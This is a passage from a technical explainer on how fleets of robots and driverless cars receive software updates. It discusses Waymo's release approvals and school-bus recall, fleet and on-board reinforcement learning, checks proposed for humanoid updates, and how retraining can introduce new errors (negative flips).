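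Each of the twelve criteria has an owner, who writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior managers uses these reports to make a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision. No formula combines the results, although a single event has been enough to block a release. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing.

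### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new version runs on the robot's computer and receives live sensor data while the existing version stays in control. The software records the moments when the two would have acted differently. Over $n$ moments, the rate of disagreement is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(o_t) \neq \pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they don't. For steering and braking, developers would count only differences above some threshold. They also have to work out which version was right each time.

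At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, explained how it had trained a network to predict when another car would cut into the lane. Tesla ran the network in shadow mode across its fleet, collected the cases it got wrong, and retrained it several times before its predictions could affect the driving. Tesla has since replaced most of that software, and it is unclear how the company uses shadow mode with its current network.

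Shadow mode would probably have revealed the school-bus fault. The old version would have waited at each bus while the new one computed that the car should move off, and the software would have recorded the difference. The method is much weaker at revealing errors that build up, because all the observations $o_t$ come from the old version's driving and the new version never encounters the results of its own actions. Behaviour cloning has the same problem. Developers can resimulate a recorded event with the new version in control and other traffic reacting to it, but the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

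### A few cars first

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how quickly each city's cars receive it, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles between cities. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog. Waymo does extra monitoring during the first stage to check whether the cars perform as predicted.

A small first stage limits the harm a new fault can do, but it also makes rare faults hard to find. If a fault occurs on average once every $M$ miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in $m$ miles is

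$$P = 1 - e^{-m/M}$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering a fault that occurs on average once every $M$ miles, the test cars must drive about $3M$ miles. If 100 cars each drove 200 miles a day, this would take 15 days for a fault that occurs once every 100,000 miles, and more than four years for one that occurs once every 10 million. The calculation assumes that the test cars meet the same situations as the rest of the fleet, but a first stage in July, for example, would include almost no encounters with school buses.

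A fault can go unnoticed at this stage, as one did in Waymo's August release. Waymo took about four weeks to install the release broadly, and the first event it later linked to the fault came on 22 September, when most cars already had the new software.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October not to hold the correction for the next regular release. After validation, the company again installed the software in stages, from 5 to 17 November. This reduced the risk from a mistake in the correction, but cars that had not yet received it still had the old fault. The last of twelve related police citations dates from 14 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to declare a recall, after every affected car had received the new software.

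### When a correction is late or incomplete

Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA still opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find the cause of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

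Waymo's correction may have made incidents much rarer, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the correction. If the count covers the following twelve months and the monthly rate of incidents fell to a fifth of its earlier level, more than half would still fall in the later period. Growth in the fleet's mileage would increase that share. A rate per encounter with a stopped bus would measure the correction's effect better than a count. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

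If an earlier version did not have the fault, developers can reinstall it. Tesla did this in October 2021 after sending a new test version of its driving software to selected customers. The next day, drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla went back to the previous version within hours and sent out a corrected one a day later. According to its recall filing, a communication fault between the car's two chips caused the problem, which affected 11,704 vehicles. Customers found the fault on public roads, but most of Tesla's cars never received it because the release was staged.

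Reinstalling an old version also removes any corrections made since, and it doesn't help if every earlier version has the same fault. Developers can instead restrict what the robots do until a correction is ready. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could drive a car into a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo had no correction ready, so it limited motorway driving, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

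Tesla has disclosed much less about how it approves a release. It seems to have no equivalent of Waymo's twelve criteria, and it has not explained which tests a version must pass, how many cars receive it first or who can stop the rollout. Waymo has its own reasons for being more open. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with many years of testing data.

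### Robots that receive new weights within minutes

Waymo took weeks to correct its cars, whereas the fleet of robot arms in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) received new weights many times in one afternoon. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, used 16 of the company's two-armed G1 robots on eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer. The other four were making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, and these usually took three to five minutes each.

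The shared vision-language-action model was first trained on 652.5 hours of earlier recordings. About half were successful demonstrations by people, and the rest came from earlier versions of the policy and from people deliberately exploring failures. The robots then worked for four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of new data. Operators could take over when something went wrong.

A run earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. To work out which movements helped, a critic network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Each action is a sequence of movements lasting one second. During this stage, training moves the estimate towards

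$$y = r + \gamma^H\, \text{Quant}_\tau\big(V(s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward earned during that second, $s'$ is the situation at the end of it, and $\gamma^H$ is a discount slightly below 1. $V$ contains a range of possible values for $s'$, from which the software picks a fairly optimistic one. It is more cautious when the range is wide. Repeated updates carry the reward for a finished cup of tea back to the grasp that began the task. The policy then moves towards

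$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Actions with higher estimated values become more likely. An action with zero probability under $\pi_\beta$, the policy learned from demonstrations, gets no weight in this target, however high its estimated value. The constant $\lambda$ controls how far the new policy may depart from the old one.

The central computer sent new weights to the robots every 50 training steps. A new version typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot, which loaded it between runs. Wang and colleagues compared the results with three other training methods and with their own method before the online stage:

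| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger, with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before the online stage | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after the online stage | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The overall 0.95 combines success rates with scores that give partial credit, so it is not a success rate. The grocery scores are the share of runs that succeeded. In the long tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points, with half a point for a success after one retry or with a small flaw. In a task with six steps, an average of 0.91 could mean that the robot always finishes but needs a retry on almost one step in five. It could also mean that the robot fails about one step in eleven and, if failures are independent, completes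 only 57 per cent of its runs without a failed step.

AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) presents this approach as a way for robots in homes, shops and factories to keep improving. The paper doesn't describe a safety review between training and use, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. In the experiment, operators could intervene when a new version behaved badly, but a household robot would need some other protection.

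RECAP, one of the methods in the comparison, comes from the US company Physical Intelligence, which used it to train its model π*0.6. Robots collect a batch of experience, the company trains on it centrally, and the new version collects the next batch. The software calculates an advantage for each action:

$$A = \sum r + V(s_{t+H}) - V(s_t)$$

An action's advantage is positive if the action brought the robot closer to success than expected. Actions with a high enough advantage get a "good" label, as do human corrections. The policy trains on all the actions and their labels, and in use it receives the "good" label as an input. Physical Intelligence reports that RECAP more than doubled the amount of work done on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. RECAP's lower scores in AgiBot's comparison are weak evidence against these results, because Wang and colleagues built their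 own version and adapted it to learn eight tasks at once.

### What 96 robots add

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests how fleet size affects learning, using up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots. People demonstrated the tasks and corrected the robots only at the start. After that, operators reset the scene, monitored safety and marked each run as a success or failure. The policy imitated only successful runs. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, found similar moments in successful runs and trained the policy on those moments more often.

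The only task that used all 96 robots was putting a phone and its accessories in a box and closing it. The success rate rose from 79.2 per cent to 86.7 per cent with 16 robots and 98.3 per cent with 96. The evaluation used 120 runs on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines of the same model. Two failures in 120 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent, which would be far too high for a task that can injure someone.

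Each robot worked for a fixed time, so a larger fleet also supplied more data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of data quantity and variety. With only eight robots, training made the policy worse than the starting version at both phone packaging and stool assembly. Phone packaging also got worse, with success falling to 64.2 per cent, when training gave equal weight to all successful runs from 16 robots. A developer that installed each new version without testing it would have sent these regressions to every robot.

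More frequent updates did not always help. With 16 robots, success was highest when new weights were sent out every 500 training steps. It was 80.0 per cent with updates every 1,500 steps and 75.0 per cent with updates every 100. When updates are very frequent, the robots may gather too little experience with any one version.

The robots depended on servers for movement as well as training, which created another risk. If a robot's control program crashed and restarted, a command computed before the crash could arrive afterwards and move the arm according to an outdated camera image. The system therefore gave each program an identifier and discarded commands meant for the one it had replaced. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time.

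### How common fleet learning is

Central training is standard for driverless cars. Waymo and Tesla both train their software on data from their fleets and send finished versions to the cars. Waymo has a regular release schedule but does not publish it. Its recall filings mention releases in November 2024 and in August and November 2025, and there were probably others in between. Tesla's driving software went from version 12 in 2024 to version 15 in 2026, with many smaller updates.

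Some warehouse robots also depend on central learning. Amazon said in 2025 that it had trained a model called DeepFleet on its warehouse data to direct robot traffic, and that this cut travel times by 10 per cent. Such a model chooses a robot's route, while other software may still control its wheels and brakes. Nguyen and colleagues report that models for humanoids are typically trained offline and their weights then frozen. The AgiBot experiments show that training and update cycles can be much faster, but they used two-armed robots with operators nearby, conditions very different from unsupervised work in customers' homes.

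Most of this evidence comes from the companies. Nobody outside Waymo has confirmed how well its Critic finds faults or how strictly its Safety Board applies the criteria. Amazon and Physical Intelligence reported their own gains, and AgiBot employees ran the 16-robot study. Recall reports are more reliable on dates and numbers of vehicles because the law requires companies to file them, but the companies themselves write the explanations of what went wrong.

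### One model, one fault

When robots share a model, one robot's experience can improve all of them, but faults spread in the same way. The two test robots in the 96-robot study benefited from runs they had never made, and Waymo could send its school-bus correction to 3,067 cars in under two weeks.

Suppose a company has 3,000 robots, each with a 1 per cent chance of a certain fault. If the chances are independent, as with bad welds, about 30 robots will have the fault, and the number will almost always be between 15 and 45. For a fault in software they all share, there is a 99 per cent chance that no robot has it and a 1 per cent chance that all 3,000 do. The average is 30 in both cases, but a company with 30 faulty robots can take them out of service and keep the others working.

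Waymo's recalls follow the second pattern. In a May 2025 report, it estimated that 100 per cent of 1,212 driving systems had a defect that could make cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) identifies these systems by their software, which predated the release of 7 November 2024. The school-bus report gives the same 100 per cent estimate for 3,067 vehicles.

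Cars that run the same software do not all fail at the same moment, because they meet different situations and store different information. An operator may therefore see only a few incidents at first and treat them as isolated. Until engineers have found the cause, it is safer to assume that any other car with that software could fail the same way in a similar situation.

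## Learning on the robot itself

A robot that trains its own network does not pass its new faults on to the rest of the fleet, but it runs on weights that nobody has tested. Researchers have shown since at least 2022 that such training can work within minutes or hours on a real robot, though it remains rare where a bad movement can injure someone.

### Collect, score, update, act

On-board learning repeats four steps. The robot acts and records what it sensed, what it did and what happened next. A reward function scores each record. The training software adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and the robot chooses its next action with the new weights.

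Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, did this with a Unitree A1, the four-legged robot from the RMA experiments. The policy set targets for its 12 joints 20 times a second. For the first minute the robot moved at random. After that, the software updated a critic network 20 times and the policy once between each action and the next. As in AgiBot's fleet training, the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of an action, and its updates reduce

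$$L = \big(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]\big)^2$$

Here $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state $s'$, and $r$ and $\gamma$ are again the reward and the discount. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

The A1 learned to walk on foam mats in about 20 minutes in all four runs. After five minutes it was inching forward, after ten it took large steps and lost its balance, and after fifteen it walked more cautiously. It also learned on a mattress, a foot of loose bark, a lawn and a hiking trail. Each surface took about 20,000 steps of experience, whereas RMA's policy had needed 1.2 billion simulated steps. This comparison slightly understates RMA's efficiency, because RMA produced a single policy for many surfaces, while Smith and colleagues trained the robot on each surface in turn.

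In early trials the A1 dived onto its head. The reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body was facing, and a robot falling on its head moves fast in that direction. The researchers changed the reward to measure speed along the ground.

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, added a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next:

$$(\hat s_{t+1},\, \hat r_{t+1}) = f(s_t, a_t; W)$$

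The policy trains mostly on sequences that this model predicts, so each real step yields many practice steps. An A1 that started on its back rolled over within five minutes, stood up 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. The researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a pole, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. These A1 results come from a single training run. A robot arm in the same study, trained at night near large windows, performed much worse when the sun rose and took about five hours to recover.

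More recent systems start from a large trained model and need less practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds a small network that edits the large model's actions. With at most ten minutes of robot data, average success rose from 42 to 97 per cent.

### Detecting a change and deciding when to stop

In these experiments people decided when training began. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, leave that decision to the robot. While it works, its world model predicts the next 15 steps, and the software later compares each prediction $\hat x$ with the measurement $x$:

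$$e_t = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \left|\hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|$$

The software averages this error over all the measured quantities and calculates a similar error for the reward. Retraining starts when either error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The software discards experience from before the change, because the robot may no longer behave the same way.

Deciding when to stop training is harder, because a good score may not last. Along with the reward, the software monitors how well the world model predicts the robot's motion, how accurately the critic estimates future reward, and how much the policy is still improving. Training continues until the reward and both prediction errors have settled. The policy can appear finished too early if the world model does not yet cover the difficult situations.

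Domberg and Schildbach tested the method on three machines:

| Robot | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One joint's gear ratio halved | Walked again in under 10,000 steps, about 2 minutes, with occasional trips |
| Simulated ANYmal | One hind leg limited to a third of its speed | Steady gait after about 5,000 steps, or 4 minutes; one run never settled and the software gave up |
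| Real model car, one-tenth scale | Move from simulation to a real track | Crashed at first; stable after about 8 minutes |
| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | Slipped and spun at first, then learned to corner more slowly |

The real car kept training for about 25 minutes after it became stable. Its reward favoured speed, so it drove faster and took corners more tightly. The rule for when to stop training therefore also determines how much behaviour changes after the original problem is fixed.

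The rule for starting retraining has weaknesses too. The socks barely changed the average prediction error, because a large error in the car's rate of turn was averaged with many small ones. The fall in reward showed the change more clearly. The rule could miss slow wear altogether if the wear shifts the recent average along with the error. At 20 steps a second, a 15-step comparison takes 0.75 seconds, in which a full-size car travelling at 20 m/s covers 15 metres. Retraining can help after a sudden failure, but the robot needs some other protection while the failure is happening.

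Some systems reduce trial and error. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace, to detect changes and resume training. A person then gives a few demonstrations. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains a drone's policy on a range of conditions learned from real flights. When a familiar wind returns, the drone identifies it and recovers in about a second, roughly five times faster than a method that fits a new correction each time.

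### Small modules on a frozen network

Most humanoids still have frozen weights after delivery. Where researchers do allow later changes, Nguyen and colleagues find that they increasingly put them in small modules that they can remove, and leave the main network alone. A common design is a low-rank adapter, which adds a product of two narrow tables to a layer's weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

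Training changes only $B$ and $A$, not $W$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the adapter has rank 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Deleting the adapter restores the old network exactly.

ResFiT, one of the systems in the survey, uses a similar idea on a real humanoid with dexterous hands. It freezes a policy cloned from demonstrations and trains a small network to correct each of its actions, using only a success-or-failure reward. The robot learned to pass objects from one hand to the other. TTT-Parkour trains the policy in simulation instead. The humanoid scans an obstacle, software builds a virtual copy, and the policy trains on the copy before the robot tries the real obstacle. The whole process takes less than ten minutes.

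Developers could also undo a change to the full network by keeping a copy of the old weights, but a module has the advantage that they can store, compare and test it separately. A module with few adjustable numbers can still change behaviour a lot. In the school bus example, where "wait" scored 4.1 and "proceed" 3.9, a module that added 0.3 to the score for "proceed" would make the car drive on.

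### Checks on a proposed update

Nguyen and colleagues set out a sequence of checks that an update should pass before a humanoid uses it:

1. A trust region limits how far one update can move the robot from its present state, so that people can still detect and reverse a mistake.
2. A verification gate tries the update in a simulator or world model.
3. A monotonicity check rejects the update if it makes any protected safety skill worse.
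4. An alignment check compares the robot's new objectives with what its operator and users want, which matters most when the robot has written its own reward.

The software installs the update only after this. People can pause learning at any time, return to an earlier version, or lock components such as a proven walking controller. If these measures fail, a separate controller can soften a fall. One such controller, SafeFall, protected a full-size humanoid in falls at 3 m/s.

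The sequence is largely a proposal. Many of the methods behind it limit a robot's actions or its training before delivery, and Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces monotonicity. If $a_k$ is the robot's performance on protected skill $k$, the condition is

$$a_k(\text{new}) \ge a_k(\text{old}) \quad \text{for every protected } k$$

Checking that a robot still has a skill after an update can take thousands of trials. Suppose it must stop when a person steps in front of it, and may fail at most once in 1,000 times. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials would have to be repeated after every update, and only a simulator could run that many.

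A simulator also needs an accurate description of the robot, but current safeguards largely overlook updates to this description. If a knee motor has weakened and the stored model still has it at full strength, all 3,000 trials test a stronger robot than the real one. The trust region limits the size of each update, but a hundred small updates can add up to a large one, so the limit should also apply to the total distance from the last version that people approved.

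### Why it is rare in safety-critical use

The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes an industrial exception, a pilot in which robots learn assembly tasks on an active production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. A factory can control who comes near such a robot and check each product afterwards. A robot learning on a street or in a home faces several problems at once.

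**A robot can cause an accident while learning to avoid it.** A robot using reinforcement learning usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and Domberg and Schildbach say this most often rules the method out in the real world. Human help makes practice much more efficient. In HIL-SERL, a system in the humanoid survey, robot arms reached 100 per cent success after one to two and a half hours of practice with an operator correcting them. Without corrections, they reached 49 per cent, even with ten times as many demonstrations. But few owners could supervise a household robot so closely.

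**Learning can erase safe behaviour.** In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a simulated running robot that repeatedly lost a leg and got it back. It had to stay below a fixed speed limit. In the table, cost rises with the time the robot spends above the limit, and forgetting is the share of performance it loses when an earlier condition returns.

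| Training method | Reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores the limit | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| CPO, which enforces the limit on average | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO with protection for old skills | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| Safe EWC, which combines protection with a penalty for speeding | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Safe EWC, which looks like a good compromise here, did badly on a harder test in which a simulated arm had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. It succeeded in only 14 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. But CPO tipped the mug more often just after the task changed, even when it returned to a task it had already practised. All the methods had information about when the task changed, which a real robot often would not have. They also applied the limits only on average, which may be acceptable for spilling coffee but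 not for hitting a pedestrian.

**A robot may be unable to measure how well it is doing.** In simulation, software can read the exact position of everything and calculate a reward. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) tested three simulated robots that had to adapt to damage without this information: a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft that had lost three of its 12 thrusters, and an arm with a bent screwdriver. Each kept a frozen reward predictor from its original training and updated only its model of how it moved. All three improved at first. Their performance then became erratic and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the arm, probably because the updated model had drifted away from the one the predictor was trained with.

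A dirty camera or a failing speed sensor affects a frozen policy only while the fault lasts, but a learning robot can store the effect in its weights. People can also mislead a learning robot, deliberately or not. For example, Smith and colleagues had to give a reward of zero whenever someone lifted the A1 to move it, which they detected from the absence of ground contact.

**Training needs a lot of computing power.** The A1's training ran on a laptop with a graphics processor. Orsula and colleagues note that their method far exceeds the power limits of space-grade computers. But very small networks can train on very small computers. *Training on the Fly* (2024) describes a miniature drone that adjusts its network within a power budget of 20 milliwatts. It uses only 512 samples so that they fit in 8 megabytes of memory.

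**Robots of the same model end up with different policies.** In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots could briefly run different versions of a shared policy while updates were arriving. If each robot learned separately on board, the differences would be permanent and would keep growing. If 3,000 robots each updated once a day, there would be 3,000 new versions a day to test. A million kilometres driven by the fleet would also be much weaker evidence about any one car, since no two would have the same weights.

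### Should a deployed policy keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop treating training as finished at release. The alternative to their proposal is periodic central retraining, which Waymo and Tesla practise. The two sides agree on more than the titles of such papers suggest, and going through the argument one premise at a time makes their disagreement clearer.

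*The world changes after release.* Behdin and colleagues name four causes: the machine's effect on its surroundings, outside changes such as wear and weather, new goals, and situations that nobody foresaw. As an example of the first, pedestrians may start stepping out in front of driverless cars if the cars always give way. Defenders of central retraining can accept all of this, since these changes are also why they retrain.

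The claim that no fixed policy that training can reach will be the best one everywhere is plausible for a street or a home. Behdin and colleagues accept that it is false for some closed problems, such as draughts, which a program has solved. But a fixed policy only has to be safe enough for a stated use until the next version arrives, and it can fall short of the optimum for years without becoming dangerous.

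*The machine receives a trustworthy score while it works.* Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to this case, which they call "measurable deployment". They concede that feedback in a home is sporadic and that a failing sensor can corrupt it. The condition is also hard to meet in driving. A Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus arrived sooner and hit no one, so a reward based on progress and collisions would have made it more likely to do the same at the next bus.

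Behdin and colleagues argue that the machine should decide when and how to update. They accept that periodic retraining is also a form of continual learning, but object that people usually trigger it, so its timing depends on what people have noticed. Their two commercial examples do not settle the matter for robots. Cursor, a programming tool, retrains the model behind its code suggestions every one and a half to two hours. With this method, it showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. But Cursor trains the model centrally and then sends it out, so this is evidence for fast central retraining. The ride-hailing company Lyft lets its matching software learn from live results, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. However, Lyft tested the system extensively before releasing it worldwide, and a bad match delays a passenger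 by a few minutes, whereas an error by a safety-critical robot can injure someone.

*A fixed policy is not the safer choice.* Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy either deteriorates or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They support this with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A policy that kept learning held the pendulum upright, while copies frozen every 30,000 steps failed as friction increased. Without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the policy that kept learning. The experiment shows that updates can come too slowly, but a controller can estimate friction with frozen weights, as RMA and adaptive control do, and the experiment did not test such a controller. Behdin and colleagues also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning, but Coursey and colleagues' results suggest that its methods are least reliable just after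 a change, when the robot most needs them.

Central retraining has a better practical record. Tesla could withdraw a faulty version within hours, and Waymo could test its school-bus correction before installing it, but that correction took weeks and incidents continued afterwards. Some of that delay is avoidable. *SOP* (2026) streams experience from a group of robots to a cloud computer, which trains one shared policy and keeps sending the updated policy back to the robots, much as in AgiBot's fleet training. The testing still takes time, and a robot that trains itself needs it too.

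None of these studies compares injuries or near misses between robots that learn on board and similar robots that receive tested updates. For cars and household robots with a network connection, the evidence favours frozen weights, quick on-board estimates of things like friction and load, and central retraining for the rest. The case for on-board learning is strongest where a robot is out of reach, and Behdin and colleagues mention the exploration of other planets. A rover with a broken wheel may have to learn to drive again without help from Earth. But Orsula and colleagues chose space robots because they often cannot measure their own reward. The case for on-board learning depends on the robot being able to do this, so it may not hold for the robots that most need to learn alone.

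## What else changes when a fault is corrected

Correcting one fault in a learned controller can change what the robot does in other situations, whether the robot trains itself or receives new weights from a server. After editing a written rule, engineers can list the code that uses it and retest that code. They can't make such a list after retraining a network, because the same weights contribute to almost everything the network does, but they can estimate how a training step on one example will affect the output for another.

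### A bus, a lorry and one training step

Let $f(x)$ be a network's output for the input $x$, and let $L$ be the loss on the example that engineers want to correct, $x'$. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}\, \nabla f(x')$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The output for any other input $x$ changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta W$, which gives

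$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\; \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when the same weights matter for both inputs and zero when the outputs for the two inputs depend on entirely different weights. The outputs for inputs that share features therefore tend to change together.

A linear model with three features can show this. The features are whether the vehicle is yellow, whether it has flashing lights and whether it is stationary, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the car stops if the weighted sum is above 0.5. A school bus that is still rolling to a halt with its lights flashing has the features (1, 1, 0) and scores 0.3, so the car drives past.

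Engineers add this bus to the training data with a target of 1 and take one step on the squared error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2$, with $\eta = 0.5$. In a linear model $\nabla f(x)$ is $x$, so the formula is exact. The derivative of the loss is $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, so the weights for "yellow" and "flashing" each rise by 0.35 and the bus now scores 1.0. The table shows what happens to other vehicles, and what would have happened if the engineers had kept the old weights and added a written rule ("also stop for anything yellow with flashing lights").

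| What the car meets | Features | Score before | Score after | Old weights plus written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus rolling to a halt | (1, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 1.00 | Stops |
| School bus at a standstill | (1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.20 | Stops |
| School bus whose colour is lost in low sun | (0, 1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 | Drives on |
| Parked yellow lorry | (1, 0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.65 | Drives on |
| Parked silver car | (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | Drives on |

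After the training step, the car stops for a parked yellow lorry that it used to pass, and it may stay behind the lorry until someone intervenes. The lorry wasn't in the new training data, but the car's response to it changed because the lorry shares one feature with the bus. The written rule doesn't change how the car responds to the lorry.

But the same sharing also let the training step correct the network's response to two other buses that nobody had added to the data. The written rule misses one of them because its author relied on a colour that the camera doesn't always register. Developers train networks largely because one correction can cover many cases that no one has listed, whereas a programmer would have to think of each one.

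Written rules also have side effects. The new rule would make the car stop for a yellow tow truck with its beacons on. If another rule tells the car to clear the way for large vehicles, someone has to decide which rule applies to a bus. Boeing ran into a similar problem when it raised the limit on MCAS's movements. Engineers can find such conflicts by reading the rules together, but evidently they don't always do so.

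In a large network $\nabla f$ has millions or billions of entries, and none is labelled with a feature such as "yellow". Engineers can compute the dot product only for scenes they have recorded, and it becomes a worse estimate of how the output will change as training takes more steps and the gradients change. In practice they test the new version to find out what else changed.

### Errors that a new version introduces

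A lower error rate does not rule out new errors. Suppose an old version gets 100 of 1,000 test scenes wrong and its successor gets 80 wrong. The update may have corrected 20 scenes and spoiled none. It may also have corrected 70 and spoiled 50. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) gives the spoiled cases a name, negative flips, and measures them with the negative flip rate:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \;\text{and}\; \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\big]$$

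Here $y_i$ is the right answer for case $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is a version's prediction. With 50 spoiled scenes the rate is 5 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this by the new version's error rate, since an accurate model cannot have many negative flips. In the example the result is 0.05/0.08, or 62.5 per cent, which is the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make.

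Such flips do not require new data. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), a new model trained on the same examples with a different network design may make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases the old one got right. It can also be less robust, so that a small, deliberate change to an image fools it but did not fool the old model. Testing accuracy on unaltered images would not detect this loss of robustness.

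Fleet developers mostly retrain because they have collected more data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) studies this situation. The straightforward method is to retrain the original pretrained model on the old and new data together. This improves accuracy but leads to a high negative flip rate.

For robots, published success rates at least put limits on the negative flip rate, which can't exceed the new version's failure rate or be smaller than the fall in success. When 96 robots supplied training data for packing phones, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. If both versions faced the same starting layouts, at most 1.7 per cent of those layouts went from success to failure. With 16 robots and equal weight on all successful runs, success fell from 79.2 to 64.2 per cent, so at least 15 per cent went from success to failure. Both limits are uncertain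 because results vary by chance between runs, but they suggest that the rate for the second update was at least roughly nine times the rate for the first, on the same task and with the same kind of robot. A single "regression rate of retraining" would therefore tell readers little about any particular update.

Driving is harder to score than classification because several trajectories may be acceptable in one scene. Developers have to decide how much worse the new trajectory must be before it counts as a regression. They can also only find flips in the cases their test set contains. If none of its 10,000 scenes includes a parked yellow lorry, the measured flip rate can be zero even if the car stops for every yellow lorry it meets.

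### Ways to keep what worked

The simplest remedy is to train the new version to agree with the old one where the old one was right, using distillation with the old model as the teacher. In the linear example, engineers could follow the training step on the bus with one on the lorry, using the lorry's old score of 0.3 as the target. The weights for "yellow" and "stationary" would each fall by 0.175. This would return the lorry's score to 0.3 and leave the bus's at 0.825, which is still high enough to make the car stop.

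Xie and colleagues, whose work *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises, state the aim as a constraint. Training should minimise the loss while keeping the negative flip rate at zero or below a chosen constant $c$. Gradient descent can't use that condition directly, because a count of flips doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so they replace it with a penalty:

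$$\min_W \; L(W) \;\; \text{subject to NFR} \le c \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad \min_W \; L(W) + \lambda\, D(W, W_{\text{old}})$$

Here $D$ measures how much the new outputs differ from the old ones. A large $\lambda$ preserves more of the old behaviour, but it may also preserve the fault that prompted the update. The guarantee is also lost, because a penalty discourages flips but does not rule them out.

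Weight interpolation needs no further training. Developers mix the two versions:

$$W = \alpha\, W_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\, W_{\text{new}}$$

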